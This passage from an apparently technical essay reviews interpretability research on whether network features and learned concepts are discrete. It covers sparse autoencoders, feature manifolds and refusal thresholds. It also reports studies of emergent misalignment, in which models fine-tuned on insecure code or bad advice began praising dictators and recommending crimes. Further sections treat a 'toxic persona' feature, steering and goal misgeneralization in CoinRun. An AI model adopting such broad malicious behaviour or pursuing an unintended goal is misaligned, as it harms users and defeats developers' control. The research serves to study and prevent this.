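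Soft borders also leave developers without an exact target. A network trained on many speakers' labels to minimise its prediction error will learn the share of people who call each chip blue. In the illustration with 40 hues, that share would rise from about 16% to 50% to 84% over three neighbouring chips. To get a yes-or-no concept, the developers would have to choose a cut-off that the speakers' usage doesn't determine.

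## Whether features inside trained networks are discrete or continuous

Two networks can arrange colours or animals in the same way even if one stores them as separate states and the other as points on a continuum. Researchers have to look inside a network, where they can read and change every number, to find out which it does. As with the theorems, the answer can differ between a network's list of features and the values each feature takes.

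### How researchers look for features

Researchers often assume that a network forms each activation by adding up the directions of the features present in the input. Suppose each activation in a layer has only two numbers, and that "French" points along (1, 0) and "formal" along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2.2, 1.6) is then one unit of French plus two units of formal. To find the direction of a known feature such as formality, researchers can subtract the average activation for informal texts from the average for formal ones.

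An SAE finds directions without labels. It turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths z, then uses z to build a copy of x:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the SAE can switch features off. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error of the copy plus λ times the sum of the strengths. Some SAEs instead keep only the k strongest features, or switch off any feature whose strength is below a learned threshold.

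The network might not use a direction that an SAE finds, so researchers also test the direction by changing the activation. To remove a feature, they subtract its strength times its direction from the activation, then run the rest of the network. Removing "formal" from (2.2, 1.6) leaves (1, 0). If the output then becomes casual French, the network probably uses that direction. Researchers can also add a feature that was absent, which they call steering.

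### How a sparse autoencoder can cut up a curve

Continuous quantities are hard for an SAE to represent. A network might represent hue as a position on a circle in activation space, running from red through green and blue back to red. A curve or surface of this kind is called a *feature manifold*. An SAE represents features only as straight directions, so it has to split the circle across several of them.

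Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. Four evenly spaced directions are enough to copy every point, but a point midway between two of them needs both at high strength, which the SAE's training penalty discourages. To copy a circle of radius 1 exactly, the strengths must total 1.27 on average with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. An SAE can therefore lower its loss slightly by dividing the circle into more, shorter arcs, each with its own feature, and the SAEs in the experiment did so. If the circle represented colour, someone who saw only 24 such features might mistake a continuous range of colours for 24 separate ones.

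Cutting up a curve can also crowd out features that really are discrete. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and it minimizes loss by using each one where it helps most. Suppose hue matters in 10% of inputs, and the loss on those inputs is 1/√n when n features share the hue circle. Going from 100 features to 101 lowers the average loss by 0.1 × (1/√100 − 1/√101), or about 0.00005. A feature for a discrete concept that removed a loss of 1 wherever the concept occurred would lower the average loss by less than that if the concept occurred in fewer than one input in 20,000, so the SAE would keep cutting up the circle. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million of the distinct features in the data, because most of its other features were used on a single manifold.

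They don't know whether real SAEs waste features on this scale. Extra features soon stopped improving their SAEs when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as points in real networks may.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fragment curves in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the model and examined how the features covered years, days of the week and colours. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which switched on once every ten years. A few directions could have spanned each curve, but the SAEs spread it over many partly redundant features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a curve can be divided in many equally good ways, which may explain some of the disagreement between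 SAEs that differ only in their random starting values.

A list of SAE features is therefore weak evidence that concepts are discrete, unless tests that don't depend on how the SAE divides up activations give the same result.

### A 3D model that stores position in regions

Position in space is continuous, but a network may still store it in discrete pieces. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on Dora-VAE, which compresses a 3D object into 4,096 short lists of numbers, one per sampled point, and then rebuilds the object from them. The SAE had 512 features and used about eight for each list. Many features each covered one region along an axis, or several stripes, even though three features, for height, width and depth, could have stored a point's position.

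Interventions gave the same impression. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed a feature for points at one end of an axis, the affected parts of the object disappeared and took shape somewhere else instead of sliding along the axis. When the researchers replaced one height feature with another, a cobbled path rose to the region of the new feature and kept its form.

They then removed 16 features, one at a time, from each of 53,000 objects, for a total of 848,000 removals. They removed each feature in steps of 5% and measured the error in the rebuilt object at every step. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly over a short interval, then slowly again. It would have grown steadily if features worked like dimmer switches. The jump was sharpest for the features that mattered most to the reconstruction.

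An SAE with 512 features could have cut a smooth representation of position into regions, so the regions alone are weak evidence that the network's own features are discrete. Miao and colleagues also trained ten SAEs of each size on different parts of the data and compared their features. The average similarity between matched features was 0.42 for SAEs with 256 features, 0.29 for those with 512 and 0.21 for those with 1,024. They suspect that similarity fell because larger SAEs have more ways to tile the same space. If the network itself had fixed regions, separate SAEs would probably agree on them.

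The S-shaped curves are better evidence because they show how Dora-VAE itself responds. But removing a feature halfway produces an activation that may never have occurred in training, so a jump there doesn't show that ordinary inputs fall into separate states. Some of the sharpness could also come from the network's last step, which classifies each point in space as inside or outside the object.

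### Why training might make features switch on and off

Miao and colleagues think that gradient descent itself makes features discrete. They write an activation as a sum of features, α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where α is a feature's *presence*, or how strongly it occurs, and e is its *identity*, the direction that carries its meaning. By the product rule, a small change in the network's parameters changes each term by

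Δ(αe) ≈ (Δα)e + α(Δe).

Because α multiplies Δe, an input affects a feature's identity in proportion to the feature's presence. Suppose a feature for height has a presence of 0.9 at the top of an object and 0.1 at the bottom. Points at the top influence the feature's identity nine times as strongly as points at the bottom, where other features have more influence. Over many steps, the feature comes to fit the top and stops being useful for the bottom, so it changes from a continuous measure of height into a marker for one region.

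The other term, (Δα)e, matters once a feature has a sharp transition between off and on. Near the transition, a slight change in presence changes the error greatly, so training pushes the presence away from the transition in one direction or the other. This would explain why the most influential features transitioned when about half of their presence was gone. Less influential features transitioned earlier or later, at different points. Miao and colleagues speculate that interference from other features falls mainly on the less influential ones, since errors in them matter less.

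The account is plausible, but it is based on examining a finished network rather than observing one during training. The argument would also apply to any network that adds features together, so it can't explain why some networks represent quantities along smooth curves. If the account is right, a region would form wherever a feature happened to be strongest early in training. Two training runs could then produce equally discrete regions in different places, with no fact about the world favouring either set.

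### Changing only the activation function

A network's design can also make its representations discrete. The activation function usually acts on each number separately. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared two versions of tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The standard version turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into (tanh x₁, tanh x₂). The alternative applies tanh to the vector's length and leaves its direction unchanged.

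For example, the inputs (3, 2) and (2, 3) point in directions 22.6 degrees apart. The alternative version keeps that angle. The standard version turns them into (0.995, 0.964) and (0.964, 0.995), which are only 1.8 degrees apart and both close to the corner (1, 1). The standard version therefore makes some directions special, and training can then arrange a network's representations around them.

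Bird trained autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, and removed the other sources of special directions so that only the activation function differed. Representations tended to form separate clusters with the standard function and to stay continuous with the alternative. Bird then compared a second family of functions and again found that the function's symmetry was the main predictor of whether representations clustered. Preliminary results also linked the clusters to larger reconstruction errors, as one would expect if the data were nearly continuous and clustering discarded some information.

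Wentworth expects concepts to be discrete because of the structure of the world. In Bird's experiment, however, both kinds of network had the same data and task, so the difference in clustering must have come from their design. Discreteness that comes from a network's design could still absorb small errors, but there would be no reason to expect the clusters to match the concepts people care about or to appear in a network with a different design. Bird accepts that networks without special directions can still form clusters when the task requires them. Miao and colleagues did not vary the activation function, so their results don't show how much of the discreteness in Dora-VAE comes from its design.

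### A curve for counting characters

Some quantities stay continuous in large networks of standard design. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. It then compares this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and checks whether the next word will fit.

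Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A method closely related to the SAE found ten features for the count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Two features were active at once for most counts, and interpolating between neighbouring features nearly reproduced all 150 averages. The ten features therefore work more like coordinates on a curve than like ten concepts of length. Dictionaries of other sizes contained the same family of features, so the division was less arbitrary than in the 3D model, although some features split further.

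The model also uses the curve. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters out of 50 and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represents the count with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

They explain the shape as a compromise. If the model stored counts along a straight line, it would have to crowd 150 values together or use very large activations for the high ones. A separate dimension for every count would leave less room for other features. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations, and leaves room for other features. Similar curves appear for years, dates and colours.

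### Seven days on a circle

A smooth curve drawn through a few points can make a network look more continuous than it is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. The researchers used 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months to test how models use these circles. Bhalla and colleagues later found that moving an activation from one day towards the next changed Llama's output smoothly.

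*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents anything between the days on the circle. The researchers moved activations around the circle in equal steps and observed how the model's output changed. When they intervened in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains.

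They then looked for inputs that would produce activations in the gaps between days. Adding a time to a sentence about a day moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a separate direction that represented the time of day changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. When a sentence said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation mostly moved from one day towards the centre of the circle rather than around the rim.

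In this network, one activation represented both a discrete variable, the day, and a continuous one, the time. This fits the idea that a network's features are discrete when the things they represent are discrete, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. For the same reason, days of the week are an easy case, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour to later work. They note that the model's output words for the seven days account for much of the step-like response, but not all of it.

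Learned concepts of actions in videos look less discrete. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted the activations of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, into at most eight clusters and measured how well the clusters distinguished contrasting kinds of action. Clusters that perfectly separated two equally common kinds would carry 1 bit of information about the kind. Liu's clusters carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits, which Liu takes as a sign of graded differences without sharp boundaries. Forcing activations into clusters should, if anything, exaggerate discreteness, but eight clusters could be too few to reveal boundaries between finer categories.

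### Stable regions and misplaced borders

The flat stretches around the weekdays seem to be part of a wider pattern. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect a language model's output, while at the borders the output changes sharply. The regions were better defined later in training and in larger models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes separate basins for text in different languages and one for refusals. Steering the first activation of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and its later activations stayed in that basin.

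Stable regions absorb small disturbances to activations while the network is running. This resembles the pull that the reply from concepts requires, but it doesn't correct errors from training. Those errors are in the parameters, which determine where the regions' borders lie.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(v − 0.5))), where v is the strength of a feature for harmful requests. At v = 0.8 it almost always refuses, and lowering v by 0.02 reduces the probability by only about 0.001. At v = 0.5, the same change reduces it by about 0.1. If training puts the curve's midpoint at 0.52 instead of 0.5, this has the same effect as lowering v by 0.02 for every request, so the model still handles clear cases correctly but treats borderline ones differently. A steeper curve would leave fewer requests uncertain, but it wouldn't correct the midpoint.

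### A variable and a threshold

A network can have a countable list of variables that each take continuous values. It then needs a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the room left on the line and the length of the next word as separate variables, almost at right angles to each other. A flat boundary can therefore separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from using only three dimensions, and some from the model's own estimates.

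Training can put this threshold in the right place because the text shows where each line broke, and a word either fits or doesn't. No equally clear fact determines where to put the threshold for an objective such as "be honest". Suppose a network has a variable for how misleading a statement is, with a value of 0.1 for a rounded figure, 0.4 for a sales pitch that leaves out a known risk and 0.95 for a flat lie. Training might select exactly this variable and still have to settle whether the sales pitch counts as dishonest. Of the three things that might be exact, choosing the variable is selection, and setting the threshold decides the extension. Developers could avoid a threshold by penalising statements in proportion to how misleading they are, but they would then have to set the size of the penalty, which is a weight.

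A misplaced threshold causes more errors when more statements lie near it. If developers want a threshold of 0.3 and training produces 0.32, the network misjudges the statements in between. That is 2% of all statements if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and almost none if nearly all lie below 0.1 or above 0.9.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports how far active features were above their thresholds in an SAE that learns a separate threshold for each feature. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 27B, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% were within 10% of theirs, so raising every threshold by 10% would switch those off. The thresholds belong to the SAE, not to Gemma, so the figures show only that a variable can be clearly on in most cases and borderline in many others.

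Beliefs come in degrees, so developers would still face intermediate cases even if they chose a variable that seems to have few, such as whether a statement contradicts what the system believes. If a system gives a claim a 40% chance of being true and asserts it without qualification, someone still has to decide whether that is a lie.

Methods that treat a network's states as discrete need a similar decision. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for patterns of activity that recur whenever a concept does, such as the word "cheese". They define each pattern by a centre and a radius, and count an activation as an instance if it falls within the radius. To set the radius, they try 40 levels of tolerance and keep the one that best separates labelled examples of the concept from everything else. Examples of "cheese" are easy to label,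 but for honesty, people would disagree most about the examples near the border, which are the ones that determine the radius.

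## Whether training settles on whole concepts

The second step of the reply from concepts is that training pulls the objective onto an existing concept. Researchers can test this by *fine-tuning* a finished model (training it further on a small new dataset) and checking whether its behaviour changes only as needed to fit the data or shifts to match some broader concept.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

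Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

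Most answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had picked for interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also used two control datasets. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't misbehave broadly, so training on code was not in itself the cause. In the other dataset, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to teach a security class, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

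The data specified only flawed code in answer to coding requests. The models moved towards something more like "malicious assistant", which covers that behaviour and much more. This suggests that a ready-made concept can attract training, as the reply requires, though in this case it was not the concept in the data.

### One direction or several

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon made the effect easier to study with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. These datasets produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In some experiments, the researchers caused broad misbehaviour by training only a *rank-1 adapter*, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a single learned vector to the activations, scaled up or down for each input. For a matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter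 has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

Soligo and colleagues then found a direction in each fine-tuned model's activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. The directions from different datasets were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces such a direction to attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

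But the agreement depends on the format of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from a wider range of datasets in the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction cut this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If both datasets had pushed the model toward the same concept of malice, stored as one direction, removing either direction should have reduced the misaligned answers.

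Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code. This roughly halved the misbehaviour on average. Bad advice given in conversation may lead to one shared direction, but the evidence doesn't support a single direction for every kind of bad example.

### Characters that a model already knows

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) suggested what the concept might be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in code and eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misbehaviour, and the matching correct datasets did not. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become more active after fine-tuning.

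The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its increase in activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

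Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers, gives further support. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

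In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested that idea by looking for the representation before any fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. He repeated this in four subject areas and found a few directions that all four largely shared.

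When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers, as often as 45.4% of the time at the highest dose. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned that behaviour another way. The experiment also covers only one model, in which the educational control failed. After fine-tuning, copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

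A single character doesn't fully describe the result either. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it often recommend illegal acts but didn't make it give incorrect facts more often. The models fine-tuned on bad advice gave incorrect facts in 61% to 92% of the relevant tests. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise reports that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in markedly different ways. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active after fine-tuning. Reactivating some of these can make a model behave well again, although suppressing many of them in the original model does little to make it misbehave. The models seem to have moved to a mixture of several features, in proportions that depend on the data.

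### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues could train such a model only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the broadly misaligned one fitted the data better for a parameter change of a given size, and random disturbances to the parameters harmed it less.

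In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the size of the training steps, which can move training from one low point of the loss to another. No run produced a model that fitted the data equally well and misbehaved much less elsewhere. They tested only a few patterns of step sizes, so narrower solutions may still exist.

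A small model shows why the broad solution might win. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers: g, which makes all answers worse, and n, which makes only medical answers worse. Medical answers get worse by kg + n and other answers by kg, where k is the advantage of the broad change. The data contain only medical questions and call for a worsening of 1, so the loss is (kg + n − 1)². Gradient descent from zero moves g k times as fast as n. When the medical answers fit the data, the other answers have worsened by

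k² / (k² + 1).

Half of the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects if k is 1, 90% if k is 3, and 99% if k is 10. Penalising changes to the other answers would instead lead to g = 0 and n = 1, much as it did for Soligo and colleagues.

In this example, training strongly favours the broad solution, but the result is not discrete. Training favours whichever change reduces the loss most for the least movement in the parameters, and n is small but never zero. The model would adopt a mixture whose proportions vary smoothly with k, although to a developer it would appear to have adopted a whole concept. A design that tolerates a 1% deviation could rely on this preference, but one that must hit its target exactly could not.

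### Whole concepts or matters of degree

The amount of misbehaviour rises with the share of incorrect training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Its misalignment score was 5.8% when a quarter of the advice was incorrect, 18.2% at half, 30.5% at three-quarters and 61.5% when all of it was. If the model simply had or lacked a malicious objective, its score would have jumped from one level to another.

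These percentages could still come from discrete concepts. A model with a score of 20% might give a wholly malicious answer one time in five, or it might have become somewhat worse in every answer, with a fifth of them bad enough to count. In the first case, the model switches between separate characters and training has adjusted how often each one appears, so the concept would be exact even though its frequency would not. In the second case, there may be no separate characters. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the scores of individual answers form two clusters, but most report rates or averages.

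Li and colleagues found a smooth pattern across questions. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). But they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which would make a mixture of very good and very bad answers look smooth.

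Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuned models have not adopted an evil character, because models instructed to be evil show no such link with distance. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the near-zero average correlation for instructed models combined −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another. In Olmo, the instructed and fine-tuned models had almost the same correlation. A model might also adopt a character only in situations that resemble its training data, which would produce the pattern they found. The character would then be a whole concept, but there would be no sharp boundary between the situations where the model adopts it and those where it doesn't.

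If training always settled on the same concept at full strength, repeated runs should agree more closely than they do. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, using different random seeds, and scored the models' answers out of 10. In DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code lowered the average score by 3.1 points more than secure code in one run and by 4.4 in the other. In Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 1.0 and 2.1, and only the second was statistically significant. Only two of the 12 models became clearly misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

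Fine-tuning also changes models in ways largely unrelated to malice. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on real chemistry answers from the Stack Exchange network caused some broad misalignment even when the answers were the most highly rated, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. Some of what looks like a new objective may be the loss of earlier safety training.

### A clean goal that nobody intended

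In an older experiment, training produced a much cleaner goal, but it was the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, but during training the coin was always at the far right. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward itself was correct.

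Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but used them for a different goal. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often.

The result fits the idea that training favours simple, reusable goals over complicated ones. But "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earned the same reward in training, so better optimisation could not have distinguished them. The test also leaves unclear whether the agent learned to reach the end wall or always to move right, since both would produce almost identical behaviour in these levels. Even a goal that looks clean in one test may be one of several that fit the results, and distinguishing them requires a level where they lead to different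 behaviour.

CoinRun and emergent misalignment pose different problems for a developer. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position made two goals equally good in training, and a few extra levels could separate them. The insecure-code data contained no examples outside coding, so the model's behaviour elsewhere came only from its earlier training and from how fine-tuning changes a network. In both cases, the developer can influence the outcome by adding examples where the candidate concepts imply different behaviour, but only after working out what the candidates are.

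### Training on principles and good examples

If training settles on whole concepts, good examples should affect a model's behavior as broadly as bad ones do. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on correct answers. Its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1% after about 120 examples of secure code, and to about 0.5% after a similar number of correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to code.

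The recovery was broad but incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated good examples seem to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

Quick recoveries can also result from superficial differences in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. This shows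 that a model can appear to learn a concept when it has mainly responded to length. The result doesn't overturn the OpenAI experiment, which used a different model and different data.

Training on a written principle is a more direct test. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", using an AI system's judgements of how well the models' answers followed it. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power or self-preservation, although the principle mentioned neither. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

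That is probably the best evidence that training can use a broad concept of good as intended. One short phrase was enough to direct the models to roughly the right concept, but details were needed to settle which cases it covered. However, what the models say about power is weak evidence of what they would do if they had it. The success of one phrase also doesn't mean that two training runs would give it exactly the same meaning.

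Training can instil a character in a similar way. *Open Character Training* (2025), by Sharan Maiya and colleagues, describes fine-tuning three open models to take on 11 characters, some caring and one malevolent. These characters held up better than characters created by instructions alone when given prompts designed to break them. The method made bad characters stable as well as good ones.

Stating a purpose for bad examples can also limit what a model learns from them, as in the educational control. *Inoculation prompting* does this deliberately by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. The model is then less likely to learn the behaviour as part of its own character. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much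 of the behaviour back.

### Sudden changes during training

Turner and colleagues reported another sign of discreteness. While they trained a rank-1 adapter, its vector turned sharply at one point, and misbehaviour rose at about the same time. To detect such a turn, researchers compare the vector at step t with the vectors five steps earlier and later:

cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎).

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it reverses. Rao and colleagues found a similar turn near step 200 when they first trained their model on risky advice. They didn't find one in the next two phases of training, and across the whole experiment such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

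The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls steadily from 80 to 60 to 40, the share of answers counted as misaligned rises from 0.04% to 2.3% to 25%. This may have happened in the OpenAI study, where the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, well before the misalignment score rose above zero.

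The timing also counts against the idea that models become malicious in order to do the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. A small increase in misalignment could have gone undetected before then, but the models learned most of the task without a large one. Models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned much earlier, and stopping before that always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned. Bad medical advice is closer to the harms in the misalignment test, so the test partly measured what these models had been trained to do.

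There is better evidence of sudden learning for skills. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's abilities consist of many small units, or *quanta*. Under this proposal, a network has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th most common quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the avoidable loss that remains after the network learns the first K quanta is roughly proportional to K^(−α). With α = 0.5, learning four times as many quanta halves that loss. Total loss can therefore fall smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly.

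Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory to skills that build on each other. They estimate the time needed to learn a quantum as

T ∝ κ / p,

where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. A skill that 10% of examples need should take half as long as an equally difficult one that 5% need. To test the theory, they trained a network on 64 small logic tasks, each of which required it to find two relevant bits in a string and report whether exactly one of them was 1. The loss on each task dropped sharply, at different times for different tasks. The average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

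They also varied how often the data included a simple task and a harder one that could build on it. When the two were almost equally common, the network learned the simple task first. When the harder task was five times as common, the network usually learned that one first, apparently through a shortcut. The correct answers were the same in both cases, so the task frequencies had changed which reusable steps the network learned. Two networks could therefore learn different sets of skills, even if the skills in each were discrete.

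Minniti and colleagues assume that quanta are discrete and then examine how well this describes a network. They trained a small language model to write numbers in words, identified 13 candidate quanta in it, and built a simplified model from those quanta. The simplified model's top-ranked word matched the original's 84.7% of the time, which is good for a simplification but leaves much unexplained. They have not tested the theory on ordinary language, and they accept that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

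Even if every skill arrived suddenly, the goals a system learns could still vary continuously. Suppose a network's aversion to deceiving users is the product of two parameters, u and v, and training minimises ½(uv − a)², where a is the strength that best fits the data. If both parameters start at 0.001, they change slowly at first because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other parameter. With a = 1, about 73% of the time the product takes to reach 0.9 passes before it reaches 0.1, and then it rises quickly. If a flaw in the data makes a equal to 0.93, the rise looks almost the same, but the aversion levels off at 0.93.

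## Whether concepts hold under distribution shift and optimisation

Training could select exactly the right concept and still leave open how it applies to cases unlike any in the training data. This is the main objection to the reply from concepts, because a capable system will meet many such cases and may search for them.

### Three ways to fail on a new case

Sometimes there is no fact about whether a concept applies, as with colours between green and blue. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the example of a couple who got a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment. A priest might say that they were never married, while the commenter would say that they were. The priest and the commenter agree about what happened, but give different weight to religious and legal definitions. More training data wouldn't reveal a right answer, because the way people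 use the word "married" doesn't determine one.

In other cases there is a correct answer, but the network has learned the boundary in the wrong place. A network whose training images show birds only in flight might classify a swimming penguin as a fish. More labelled examples can correct this kind of error if the developers know which ones to add.

A concept can also split when a system learns to make finer distinctions. People used the word "jade" for centuries before mineralogists found in the nineteenth century that it covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Speakers kept the word for both, but nothing in their earlier usage ruled out keeping it for just one. Developers can't label such cases in advance because they don't yet know about the distinction.

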